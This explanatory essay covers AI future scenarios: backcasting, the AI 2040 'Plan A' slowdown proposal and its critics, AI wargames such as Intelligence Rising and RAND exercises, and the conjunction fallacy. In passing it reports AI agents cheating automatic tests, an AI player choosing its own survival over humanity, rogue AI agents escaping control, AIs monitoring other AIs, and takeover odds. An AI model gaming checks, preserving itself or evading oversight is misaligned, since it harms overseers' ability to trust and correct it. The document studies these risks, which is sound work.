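Other writers have used the same form to describe different futures. In October 2025 Alex Kastner, writing for the AI Futures Project, published a scenario in which the head of an AI company quietly takes over the world. In AI 2027's hopeful ending, a committee of company leaders and officials gains that power instead. Both scenarios assume that AI will soon be capable enough to make such a takeover possible.

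The Centre for Future Generations, which had informally sought feedback from the AI 2027 team, challenges that premise in its Plateau story. In the story, useful training data is running short by 2026, and AI agents learn to fool the automatic checks on their work instead of doing it properly. American investment stalls while Europe builds on openly available models, and by 2027 attention has shifted to smaller, cheaper systems that run locally.

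The two stories differ on what happens when developers train AI on tasks a computer can mark. In AI 2027, this training makes OpenBrain's models excellent programmers, and their programming then speeds up everything else. In Plateau, the models mostly learn to cheat. Developers can investigate this by checking whether AI-written code that passes automatic tests also works in real use. The progress in coding agents that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 supports AI 2027 on this point, although an AI can become much more useful while still cheating on some of its tests.

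## Scenarios as plans that work back from a desired future

*Backcasting* starts from a future that people want and works back to the steps that would lead there, whereas AI 2027 and the stories written in reply project forward from the present. Backcasting is most useful when current trends lead toward an unwelcome future, since extending those trends only describes the problem in more detail.

The method grew out of arguments about energy in the 1970s, when most forecasters expected demand to keep rising and asked how many power stations that would require. The American physicist Amory Lovins instead described a "soft energy path", in which efficiency and renewable sources gradually took over, and asked what would make it possible. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, coined the name "energy backcasting" in 1982. His 1990 paper *Futures under glass* extended the method to environmental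 and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. Karl Dreborg's 1996 article *Essence of Backcasting* recommends it for long-term problems that prevailing trends help to cause. The consultancy The Cynefin Co counts Dreborg's article among the method's defining texts.

### From the end state to the first step

Planners begin by exploring a range of possible futures. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises doing this as a separate exercise, because otherwise the "desired future" tends to closely resemble the present. Planners then choose an end state and describe it precisely enough to tell whether a country has reached it. Next, they ask what would have to be true at earlier dates and whether those conditions are physically feasible. They look for policies only after that, an order that also appears in a definition reproduced by the website ProcessArts.

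Suppose a government wants no coal power in 2050, and coal plants usually run for 40 years. Any plant that opened after 2010 would have to close early. Owners will resist, so the government needs a compensation law well before the closures start. It also needs other sources of power in place before each plant closes.

Working backwards can show that a step is needed, but not that anyone would take it. Some planners therefore check their work by also forecasting forwards. The futurist Andy Hines and his colleagues worked back from scenarios for 2090 to 2060, and from there to 2035. They then forecast forwards from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results for plausibility.

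Kok (2011) describes backcasting scenarios as inherently normative, meaning that they rest on a judgement about which futures are good. A normative scenario fails if its steps would not produce the promised end state, or if people who reached that state would regret it, whereas a prediction fails if events turn out differently. A manifesto also sets out what its author wants, but it can leave out the steps for getting there. Predictions and recommendations can be hard to tell apart because, as *Backcasting* (Blog of the APA, 2026) points out, a scenario becomes more likely if enough people work towards it.

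The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, tried this with AI in a 2022 worldbuilding contest. The rules fixed the end state as a hopeful world in 2045, at least five years after AGI arrived, with no major war or catastrophe along the way. Entrants had to supply a year-by-year timeline and short stories about daily life. The contest produced many descriptions of a good future, but entrants didn't have to show that governments with opposing interests would agree to the steps.

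### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, took on that harder task in *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* calls its recommendation Plan A. It assumes that companies will probably build superintelligence within one to ten years and that, in a race, people would lose control of it or a tiny group would gain enormous power. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040; without intervention, it would arrive in 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that 2030 was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and that he himself expected superintelligence sooner.

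*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) outlines the plot year by year. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the United States proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Both governments pause new training runs, companies declare their chip purchases and sales, and inspectors visit data centres. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of computing power.

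When research restarts in 2030, data centres are split into two kinds. Those that run finished models for customers stay private, but slow connections between their chips make them very inefficient for training. Training and research happen in the other kind, under inspectors from several countries, and the companies have to publish nearly all of that work. Outsiders can then check whether a company is following the rules or has given its AI a secret loyalty. Competitors can also copy the methods, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

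In Plan A, AI matches top human experts in every field by 2035, and governments stop raising its capabilities. They use these systems to study alignment without fully trusting them. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the precautions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch every action and report anything suspicious to people. The authors don't expect such measures to contain a superintelligence, which is why governments pause at this level. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making everyday policy. Work towards superintelligence then resumes.

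### Where the plan runs backwards and where it runs forwards

The case for publishing research works backwards from the goal that no company or country dominates AI. To achieve this, several countries need leading AI companies. Those companies need access to the best methods, so the methods must be public. Governments will accept this only if they can verify that rivals aren't training better models in secret, which requires knowing where the chips are.

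The rough deadline also comes from working backwards. Alexander lists several reasons why a slowdown can't last indefinitely. Arms-control agreements lapse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government could also use hidden chips to train a dangerous AI, though the team estimates that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let a university laboratory do the same. The alignment work therefore has to finish within a decade or two. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the last step, superintelligence, follows soon after the 2040 handover mainly for the sake of the story, and aligned AIs could take until 2100 if they needed to.

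The story runs forwards from the 2029 decision. The scenario presents the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and its effects as predictions. It assumes that the United States makes good choices, but other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The forward part therefore tests the plan, a method the AI Futures Project calls "scenario scrutiny". If nobody can write a believable story in which a policy succeeds, the policy probably has a flaw.

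Working forwards reveals problems that are not obvious from the goal alone. Suppose AI lets the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would have grown by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)^10, or about nine, enough to restart the arms race. The story therefore has governments confine AI-driven growth to economic zones that all sides monitor.

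Another problem is that if the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, a new race would have far more computing power behind it. The proposed solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". New data centres contain self-destruct switches that either power can use. As a cruder safeguard, China builds its data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal fails, each country could seize the other's data centres, though the owners would presumably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes that losing the machines this way would be less likely to start a war than missile strikes.

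### The alternatives and their odds

The authors compare Plan A with other American responses. Hamamoto reproduces estimates from a supplement by Lifland. Lifland is confident that Plan A is better than Plans B to D, but he is not confident in the exact figures. The time and takeover columns give Lifland's medians, assuming each plan starts in early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates.

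| Plan | What happens | From automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down under a verified deal | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
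| C | The leading company gives up part of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments halt frontier development indefinitely | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not listed separately |

On these figures, the plan the authors recommend is among the least likely to happen, and it still carries a 28 per cent chance of disaster. By August, Kokotajlo had raised his odds for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut those for Plan D from 30 to 20. Lawfare's host linked the change to an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which 1,000 employees of AI companies called for governments to be able to slow development.

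### Does too much have to go right?

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects responses from dozens of readers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, first felt that Plan A needed too many improbable things to go right. He then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem, and that Plan A was still the best plan available. Mowshowitz adds that every real future contains unlikely events. That is true, but a plan that needs fewer lucky breaks is still better, other things being equal.

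Kokotajlo replies that people should recommend what would be good even if their audience probably won't listen. His co-author Ryan Greenblatt argues that the plan would still help if governments carried out only part of it, or did it badly. This is plausible for tracking chips and publishing safety research, which could be useful without the rest, but less plausible for the whole package, as an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, shows.

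Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the new data centres to wooden structures that a city builds while holding back a fire. If the fire gets through, the structures make it spread faster. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would speed up AI research about threefold, and a hundred times as much would speed it up tenfold. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, estimates that a tenfold cut would slow takeoff about sixfold, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If that ratio also held for increases, a hundredfold rise would speed up takeoff 36 times. A half-finished Plan A, with the extra chips but without reliable self-destruct switches, could therefore be worse than no deal. Larsen suggests writing a version that limits chips rather than algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce.

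### Who wants this future?

Some critics reject the scenario's goal or its pace. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique drafts, calls the result an optimistic forecast and finds it hard to tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. He would prefer a much slower handover to AI. According to thezvi, the authors would too, and Larsen has pointed readers to a supplement that separates their hopes from their concessions. One concession is the gap in the payments that replace wages. Americans receive $45,000 each in the first year, while people abroad receive an average of $1,200. The authors describe this gap as politically realistic, not fair, but someone who reads only the main story could think it is part of the goal.

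Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that people working with AI would reach the right answers about alignment, and prefers Plan S. His colleagues' paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research, while people keep access to today's safe applications. The *AI 2040* team is sympathetic but expects a full halt to collapse within about a decade, after which the world would race again with less alignment research done. The choice depends largely on how long a treaty could last and how hard alignment is, and nobody has good evidence on either.

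Other critics see no reason to slow down. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the premise of near-omnipotent superintelligence implausible, and one commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted the authors to consider what would happen under their plan if AI self-improvement stalled. Aventine also reports a civil-liberties objection that the controls would violate the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and restrict government searches.

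### Did the authors choose obstacles they could overcome?

Anyone who writes both a plan and the story of its success can assume away the hardest problems. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) deals with hidden chips and Chinese cheating in great detail, but its plan meets little political resistance in the United States. In the 2030s the political will for reform comes largely from trustworthy AI advisers that help voters and politicians foresee the results of their choices. A reader commenting on the announcement objected that the scenario did not consider a US government takeover of the AI companies, for which the government would have both motives and legal powers. Plan B comes close, since by Hamamoto's account it merges the major American companies' staff, chips and algorithms into one project that the president ultimately controls. In Plan A, however, existing companies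 keep training the models. Another reader, Kyle Corbitt, could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that their country would be easy to invade.

Making a recommendation to American policymakers requires considering what would happen if they followed it, which justifies assuming the decision in 2029. It is a weaker defence of assuming good decisions over the next eleven years, when several later governments would also have to choose well.

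The story's economics, in which output grows by about 50 per cent in 2032 alone, raises a similar doubt. The economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) argues in *Superintelligence soon* that weaknesses in the economic argument cast doubt on the rest of the imagined world and on the policies that depend on it. Mowshowitz also finds the growth figures too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive lower ones. The verification scheme might survive slower growth, but public support is less certain because there would be less money to compensate people who lose their jobs.

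Ngo objected that the authors treated a race with China as a given and neglected domestic politics. In the story, little of importance happens until the two countries reach a deal. The authors have since changed their minds on this point. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he now thinks serious domestic regulation should probably come first, because it would make a deal with China more likely. In August the team published tentative proposals for such rules, including a temporary pause and a minimum share of computing power for safety work.

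Larsen has asked other people to write out competing plans in the same detail. He argues that people who make proposals to fit many possible futures never have to work through the trade-offs in any one of them. He suggests an indefinite halt, a version of Plan A that starts with domestic regulation, treaties that limit stocks of chips, and a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He also wants versions of Plan A that change one of its assumptions, and stories about worse plans that governments might find easier to adopt. One assumption he singles out is that governments can eventually agree on whether they are able to stop the theft of AI models. In the story, they agree by January 2030. Larsen says they could agree later without harming the plan, but if they never agreed, the pause on training would have no clear end.

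## Scenarios acted out or written as fiction

A person who writes a scenario alone has to decide every character's moves, including the opponents'. In a role-play game, other people play the opponents and pursue their own aims, so they may do things a lone author would not have written.

In 1999, New Zealand's government split its state electricity generator into three. To learn how the new market would behave, executives at Contact Energy, a private competitor, played the managers of the generating companies in simulated trading sessions. The results differed so much from what the executives believed that they ignored them. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) quotes a Contact manager who later said the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

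### Green's experiments

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested this more systematically by having people predict the outcomes of six real conflicts using one of three methods. The judges, mostly students, read a description and picked the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists received the same material and were asked to use their expertise. The role-players, also mostly students, each received one role before reading about the conflict. They then met in groups, negotiated for up to about an hour, and recorded the decision they reached.

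One conflict was a nurses' strike over pay. In each group, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. Eighteen of the 22 groups reached the same settlement as the real parties. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in all six conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
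| Manufacturer proposes a sales partnership | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company decides on new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's board decides about a harmful drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The game theorists' lead over the students came from the drug company case, in which the other party, the consumers, was absent. On the other five conflicts, the game theorists averaged 28 per cent, the unaided students 27 per cent and role-play 61 per cent.

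Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred, in case the earlier ones were unsuited to game theory. Across all eight conflicts, the game theorists were right 31 per cent of the time, unaided students 32 per cent, and role-players 62 per cent.

A later experiment suggests that one author may not be able to do the same job by thinking hard about each side. For *Role thinking* (2011), Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong asked people to consider how every party in a conflict saw the situation before predicting the outcome. Only about a third of the predictions were correct, barely better than chance. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time, so the gain seems to come from the interaction.

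The comparison with game theory is less reliable. Green contacted 558 game theorists, but only 21 sent predictions. They were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Students who rated their explanations for use of game theory gave an average of 2.2 out of 10. A careful game-theoretic model might have done better. In a commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argued instead that biases in the design favoured the theorists. But he had supplied much of the data on four of the six conflicts, so his verdict was not independent.

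### How an AI role-play game runs

Intelligence Rising is the AI game with the longest published record. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions, and CSER's *Intelligence Rising* lists five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game. (CSER is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.)

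The facilitators first divide the players into teams, typically four according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), representing technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Each team has its own aims and can keep its plans from the others. Each turn represents a longer stretch of real time. During a turn, the teams negotiate with one another and choose what to research and what other actions to take, some of them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with dice, and tells each team what it would plausibly learn. The next turn starts from the changed situation. After the game, the players discuss what they did and why.

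Suppose that in a game, a company assures its government that half of its research budget goes to safety, but spends nearly the whole budget on capability. A rival government hears of a breakthrough, offers talks and secretly tries to steal the model. The umpire rolls dice and the theft succeeds. The first government now has to respond to a rival whose strength it underestimates, while relying on safety work that doesn't exist. A single author writing this story would have to plan the misunderstanding, whereas in a game it arises because each team knows only part of what is going on.

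The AI 2027 team's exercise also has a player for the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes playing this role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in AI 2027. A dice roll set the AI's values. In Adler's game, it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity, though it was not evil.

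RAND's "Day After" exercises take two hours and require no preparation. Ten to 16 players act as members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, they hear about a crisis, discuss options their staffs have drawn up, and agree on advice for the president. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they reconsider. Nobody plays China or the AI, and the designers write opponents' moves in advance, so the exercises can show how officials would argue but can't produce a surprising move by an opponent.

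### What happened in the games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. In these games, companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Teams also made international agreements, but these were often hard to sustain.

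These patterns are plausible, but the game's designers helped identify them, and the game's rules may have encouraged some of them. A game about developing powerful technology gives players a reason to develop it. Players also know that nobody will die if they order a missile strike, which may make them bolder than a real cabinet.

The same problem is clearer in the AI 2027 exercise. AI Futures Project's *About Us* reports more than 30 runs, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game takes four hours and starts in April 2027 of the scenario, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Most runs end with superintelligence, but this isn't evidence that superintelligence is near, because the rules set the pace. The differences between runs are more informative. Some governments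 do almost nothing and leave the leading company in charge. Cyberattacks happen in every run, while China invades Taiwan in some, and a few have ended in a world war.

The AI Futures Project also drew on tabletop exercises for *AI 2040*, whose Plan A depends on an American proposal to slow down. Two games tried this with different countries in the lead. In one, a competent American government that feared AI takeover organised a pause, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and international influence to bargain with than the United States, though Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly. Two games can't settle how real diplomacy would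 go, but they raise the question of what other countries could do if Washington refused, which the written plan leaves open.

RAND has run the most sessions. Girven, who works on the exercises, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading around the world. Fifty people played the scenario over four runs, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

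The scenario centred on an unexplained attack, and players first wanted to know who was responsible. Their preferred responses to the possible culprits were incompatible. If China had done it, they wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China could antagonise the country whose help it needed most. Players also found steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of water and power systems.

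Disagreements about the technology drove the argument in another scenario. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six sessions in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and an American company then claims to have built it already. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players could not resolve this division in two hours of discussion.

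*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a model from a company that the state had funded and publicly backed. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. A government can fix both problems before a crisis, so these findings are more useful than a guess about how the crisis would end.

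In participatory workshops, people think through scenarios together without necessarily playing rivals. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, came out of a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are also rehearsing for a public and political backlash after an AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack.

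### Why the accuracy may not carry over

Green's 64 per cent is weak evidence that AI games can be trusted. His role-players chose from a short list of possible decisions, and their choices could be compared with a real decision, whereas players and umpires in AI games invent the outcomes as they go. Green's conflicts also took place in familiar settings. Students understand what a strike is and what a pay rise is worth, but nobody knows how well a given safety technique will work on a system more capable than any that exists, so an umpire has to make a ruling or roll dice.

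The AI's role is also hard to play. Adler pointed out that his plans were probably worse than anything a superintelligence would devise. An umpire can compensate by declaring that the AI persuades a president or breaks into a network. But the result then depends more on the umpire's beliefs about AI and less on the interaction between players, which seems to have made Green's method work.

Language models could play some roles or act as umpires, which would make it cheap to run a game hundreds of times. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a model's output would then determine both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. The model's rulings may be opaque, and it may not come up with unusual strategies. Matlin argues that nobody should base policy on such games without an auditable case that they are safe to use, and that for now the games should be used to find faults in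 the models.

Another strength of Green's experiments was that multiple groups role-played each conflict. A single group was still wrong about a third of the time, but in five of the six conflicts most groups chose the decision made in the real conflict. RAND averaged fewer than six runs for each of its nine scenarios, with 52 runs in total, and Smith and colleagues changed theirs slightly between sessions.

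Some narrower questions about AI do resemble Green's conflicts. Armstrong reviewed research on role-playing and found that it predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to large changes. An American offer to let inspectors into data centres if China does the same would fit that description. Researchers could list China's possible replies in advance, have several dozen groups act out the negotiation, and publish the most common result before any real offer. The players' seniority might matter little, since expertise did not appear to improve accuracy in Green's research. Organisers of AI exercises have mostly focused on recruiting senior players instead of running the same game many times.

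### Science fiction prototypes

Fiction can give readers some of the same experience without bringing a dozen people together. As Intel's futurist, Brian David Johnson had to imagine how people would use computers years ahead because chips take so long to design. His *Science Fiction Prototyping* (2011) sets out five steps for turning current research into a story. A writer could use them, for example, to explore an AI agent that negotiates people's rent.

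1. Choose the technology and build a world around it. A family in a large city lets its agent handle the landlord.
2. Find the point at which the technology changes something important. Landlords adopt agents too, and rents start to change every day.
3. Follow the effects on people. The family can no longer plan a month ahead.
4. Bring the characters to a decision. The tenants in the building agree to switch their agents off and bargain together.
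5. Ask what the story has taught its authors. The engineers might add a setting that fixes the rent for a year.

A prototype differs from an ordinary short story in its last step. The writer takes the result back to the people who build the technology, and they can change its design before it exists.

*AI 2041* (2021), by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan, similarly pairs each of its ten stories with an essay by Lee on the technology. In one story, a family in Mumbai signs up with an insurer whose AI adjusts premiums according to their behaviour. The premium rises when the daughter grows close to a boy from a lower caste. Nobody has told the system to discriminate, but it discourages whatever raises costs, and its data link the friendship to higher costs. A two-by-two matrix could include "biased AI" as an outcome, but the story shows how an ordinary commercial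 goal could produce it and how it would feel to the girl.

Armed forces use fiction to look for threats that their planners might overlook. In 2019 the French defence ministry announced its Red Team, a group of science fiction writers and artists who, advised by scientists and officers, would imagine conflicts between 2030 and 2060. In one of its published scenarios, people live in personalised digital environments that filter what they see and hear. The army has to evacuate a city after a biological attack, but the inhabitants no longer share a picture of reality and may not believe there is an emergency. Even a planner who doesn't believe the rest of the story can use it to ask how soldiers would warn people who don't trust any common source of news. The ministry kept other scenarios secret, so outsiders can judge only part of the work.

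### Design fiction

Designers make objects from imagined futures instead of, or alongside, writing stories. Julian Bleecker's 2009 essay *Design Fiction* helped establish the practice. A designer chooses a change in the world and makes, in convincing detail, an ordinary object that would exist as a result, such as a manual, an advertisement or an insurance form. Viewers then work out what kind of society would need it. Bleecker's studio, the Near Future Laboratory, produced a mail-order catalogue of such products.

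Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who taught design in London, wanted to use objects to get people arguing about which futures they would choose. For *United Micro Kingdoms*, shown in 2013, they divided an imaginary England into four regions with different politics and gave each its own transport. In the region run by computers and markets, self-driving cars constantly calculate the cheapest route and charge for the road space they use. Visitors could object to living that way without first deciding how likely it was.

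The best-known AI example is a short film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), by the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It opens with a product launch for tiny drones that identify people by their faces and kill them, then shows attackers using the drones on politicians and students. Campaigners screened it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. The defence analyst Paul Scharre objected that governments would be unlikely to mass-produce such drones for terrorists and that defences would be available. The scenario was specific enough for him to dispute point by point, but most viewers would not have had the knowledge to do so.

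There is little evidence that games or fiction about advanced AI change decisions. Organisers can report that players found a game helpful, and film-makers can count viewers, but neither shows whether people acted differently afterwards. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may not have caused this opposition, since people who already disliked such weapons may have had different tastes in films. Vivid stories can also make unlikely events seem probable.

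The clearest case of influence began by accident. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. As Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked his top general whether it could really happen. The general looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than that. Fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film prompted Reagan's question, but answering it required an investigation by people who knew the real systems.

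## Does detail make a scenario more useful or more misleading?

Each detail that a writer adds to a scenario makes it less likely to happen exactly as written, yet readers often find the fuller version easier to believe. The loss of probability follows from the *conjunction rule*. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every future that contains both events is also a future that contains A. "China steals an American AI model and the United States retaliates" can't be more probable than "China steals an American AI model", however natural the retaliation seems.

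The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give about 11 per cent, and ten steps at 90 per cent each give about 35 per cent.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
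| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The probability of each step in a scenario depends on the steps before it. A huge rise in spending on data centres might be doubtful on its own but almost certain once AI has automated AI research. A critic who multiplies the separate probabilities of such steps will usually get a figure that is too low. A critic can also make any forecast look unlikely by splitting one event into five steps and giving each a probability of 80 per cent, which multiply to about 33 per cent.

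### The bank teller and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break the conjunction rule. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

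The mistake was hard to remove. When students could choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize, 56 per cent still picked the longer one. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on a version with rating scales, but 36 per cent of them still got it wrong. In similar problems about patients' symptoms, practising doctors, despite their expertise in the subject, rated a combination of symptoms as more likely than the less likely symptom alone 91 per cent of the time.

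The experiment closest to scenario planning took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers) was 0.14 per cent in the first group and more than three times as high, 0.47 per cent, in the second.

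No forecaster saw both versions, so none knowingly preferred the longer one. Perhaps those who read only about the break never thought of Poland, and reading about the invasion reminded the others of a real possibility. If so, the extra detail made up for a failure of imagination, which is what Wack wanted scenarios to do. But the first group should have allowed for every route to a break, including Poland, so the two averages can't both be right.

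Tversky and Kahneman suggest a different mechanism. People find it easier to judge how likely a break would be *if* the Soviets invaded than how likely both events are, and the higher conditional figure then raises their estimate for both. A reader of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake by judging how likely an AI takeover would be if the events in the earlier chapters happened, and forgetting that those events might not happen.

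Causes and motives seem to make the longer version attractive. In one problem, 58 per cent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the age described a second, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29 per cent. In another problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. 23 per cent thought the suspect was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict, but 50 per cent did when the, murder came with a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police. Scenario writers deliberately include causes and motives because a storyline is useless without them.

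### Three effects that people confuse with the conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy involves two different events, one of which includes the other. Imagining a single event can also make it seem more likely, even when no detail is added. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Explaining the result as well as imagining it made no further difference. A second experiment, about college football, had mixed results. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but not a better record.

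The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who imagine or explain a possibility treat it as true for a while and check how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem and what information they look for, and they neglect the alternatives. If he is right, labeling a story as only one possibility may do little good, because readers can't follow the plot without temporarily accepting it.

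A third effect, *unpacking*, appears when only the description of an event changes. People give a higher probability to death from "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than to death from an accident, though both phrases cover the same deaths. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Koehler, explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Spelling out a possibility raises its judged probability, and spelling out its alternatives lowers it. A report that lists six ways to lose control of AI but only briefly mentions continued control therefore makes loss of control seem more likely, even if everything in the report is true.

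Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the term *narrative fallacy* in *The Black Swan* (2007) for the habit of fitting facts into a story and then believing that one understands why they happened. It mostly concerns the past and need not involve any estimate of probability. The legend of Shell's foresight is an example, since it turned a mixed record into a story about a visionary. In a related finding, Tetlock and Lebow reported in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001) that experts strongly committed to a general theory were more likely to reject the idea that events they could already explain had nearly gone another way. A scenario writer who has a neat account of how AI has developed so far may extend it into the future too confidently.

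These effects call for different remedies. People make fewer conjunction errors when they consider each part separately. In another version of the heart-attack problem, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Asking first for the share of men over 55 cut this to 31 per cent. Asking for numbers of men out of 100, instead of percentages, cut it to 25 per cent, and doing both cut it to 11 per cent. But a reader who considers each part of one story separately may still neglect possible futures that nobody has described. The obvious remedy is to describe several futures in similar detail, but this can also go wrong.

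### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

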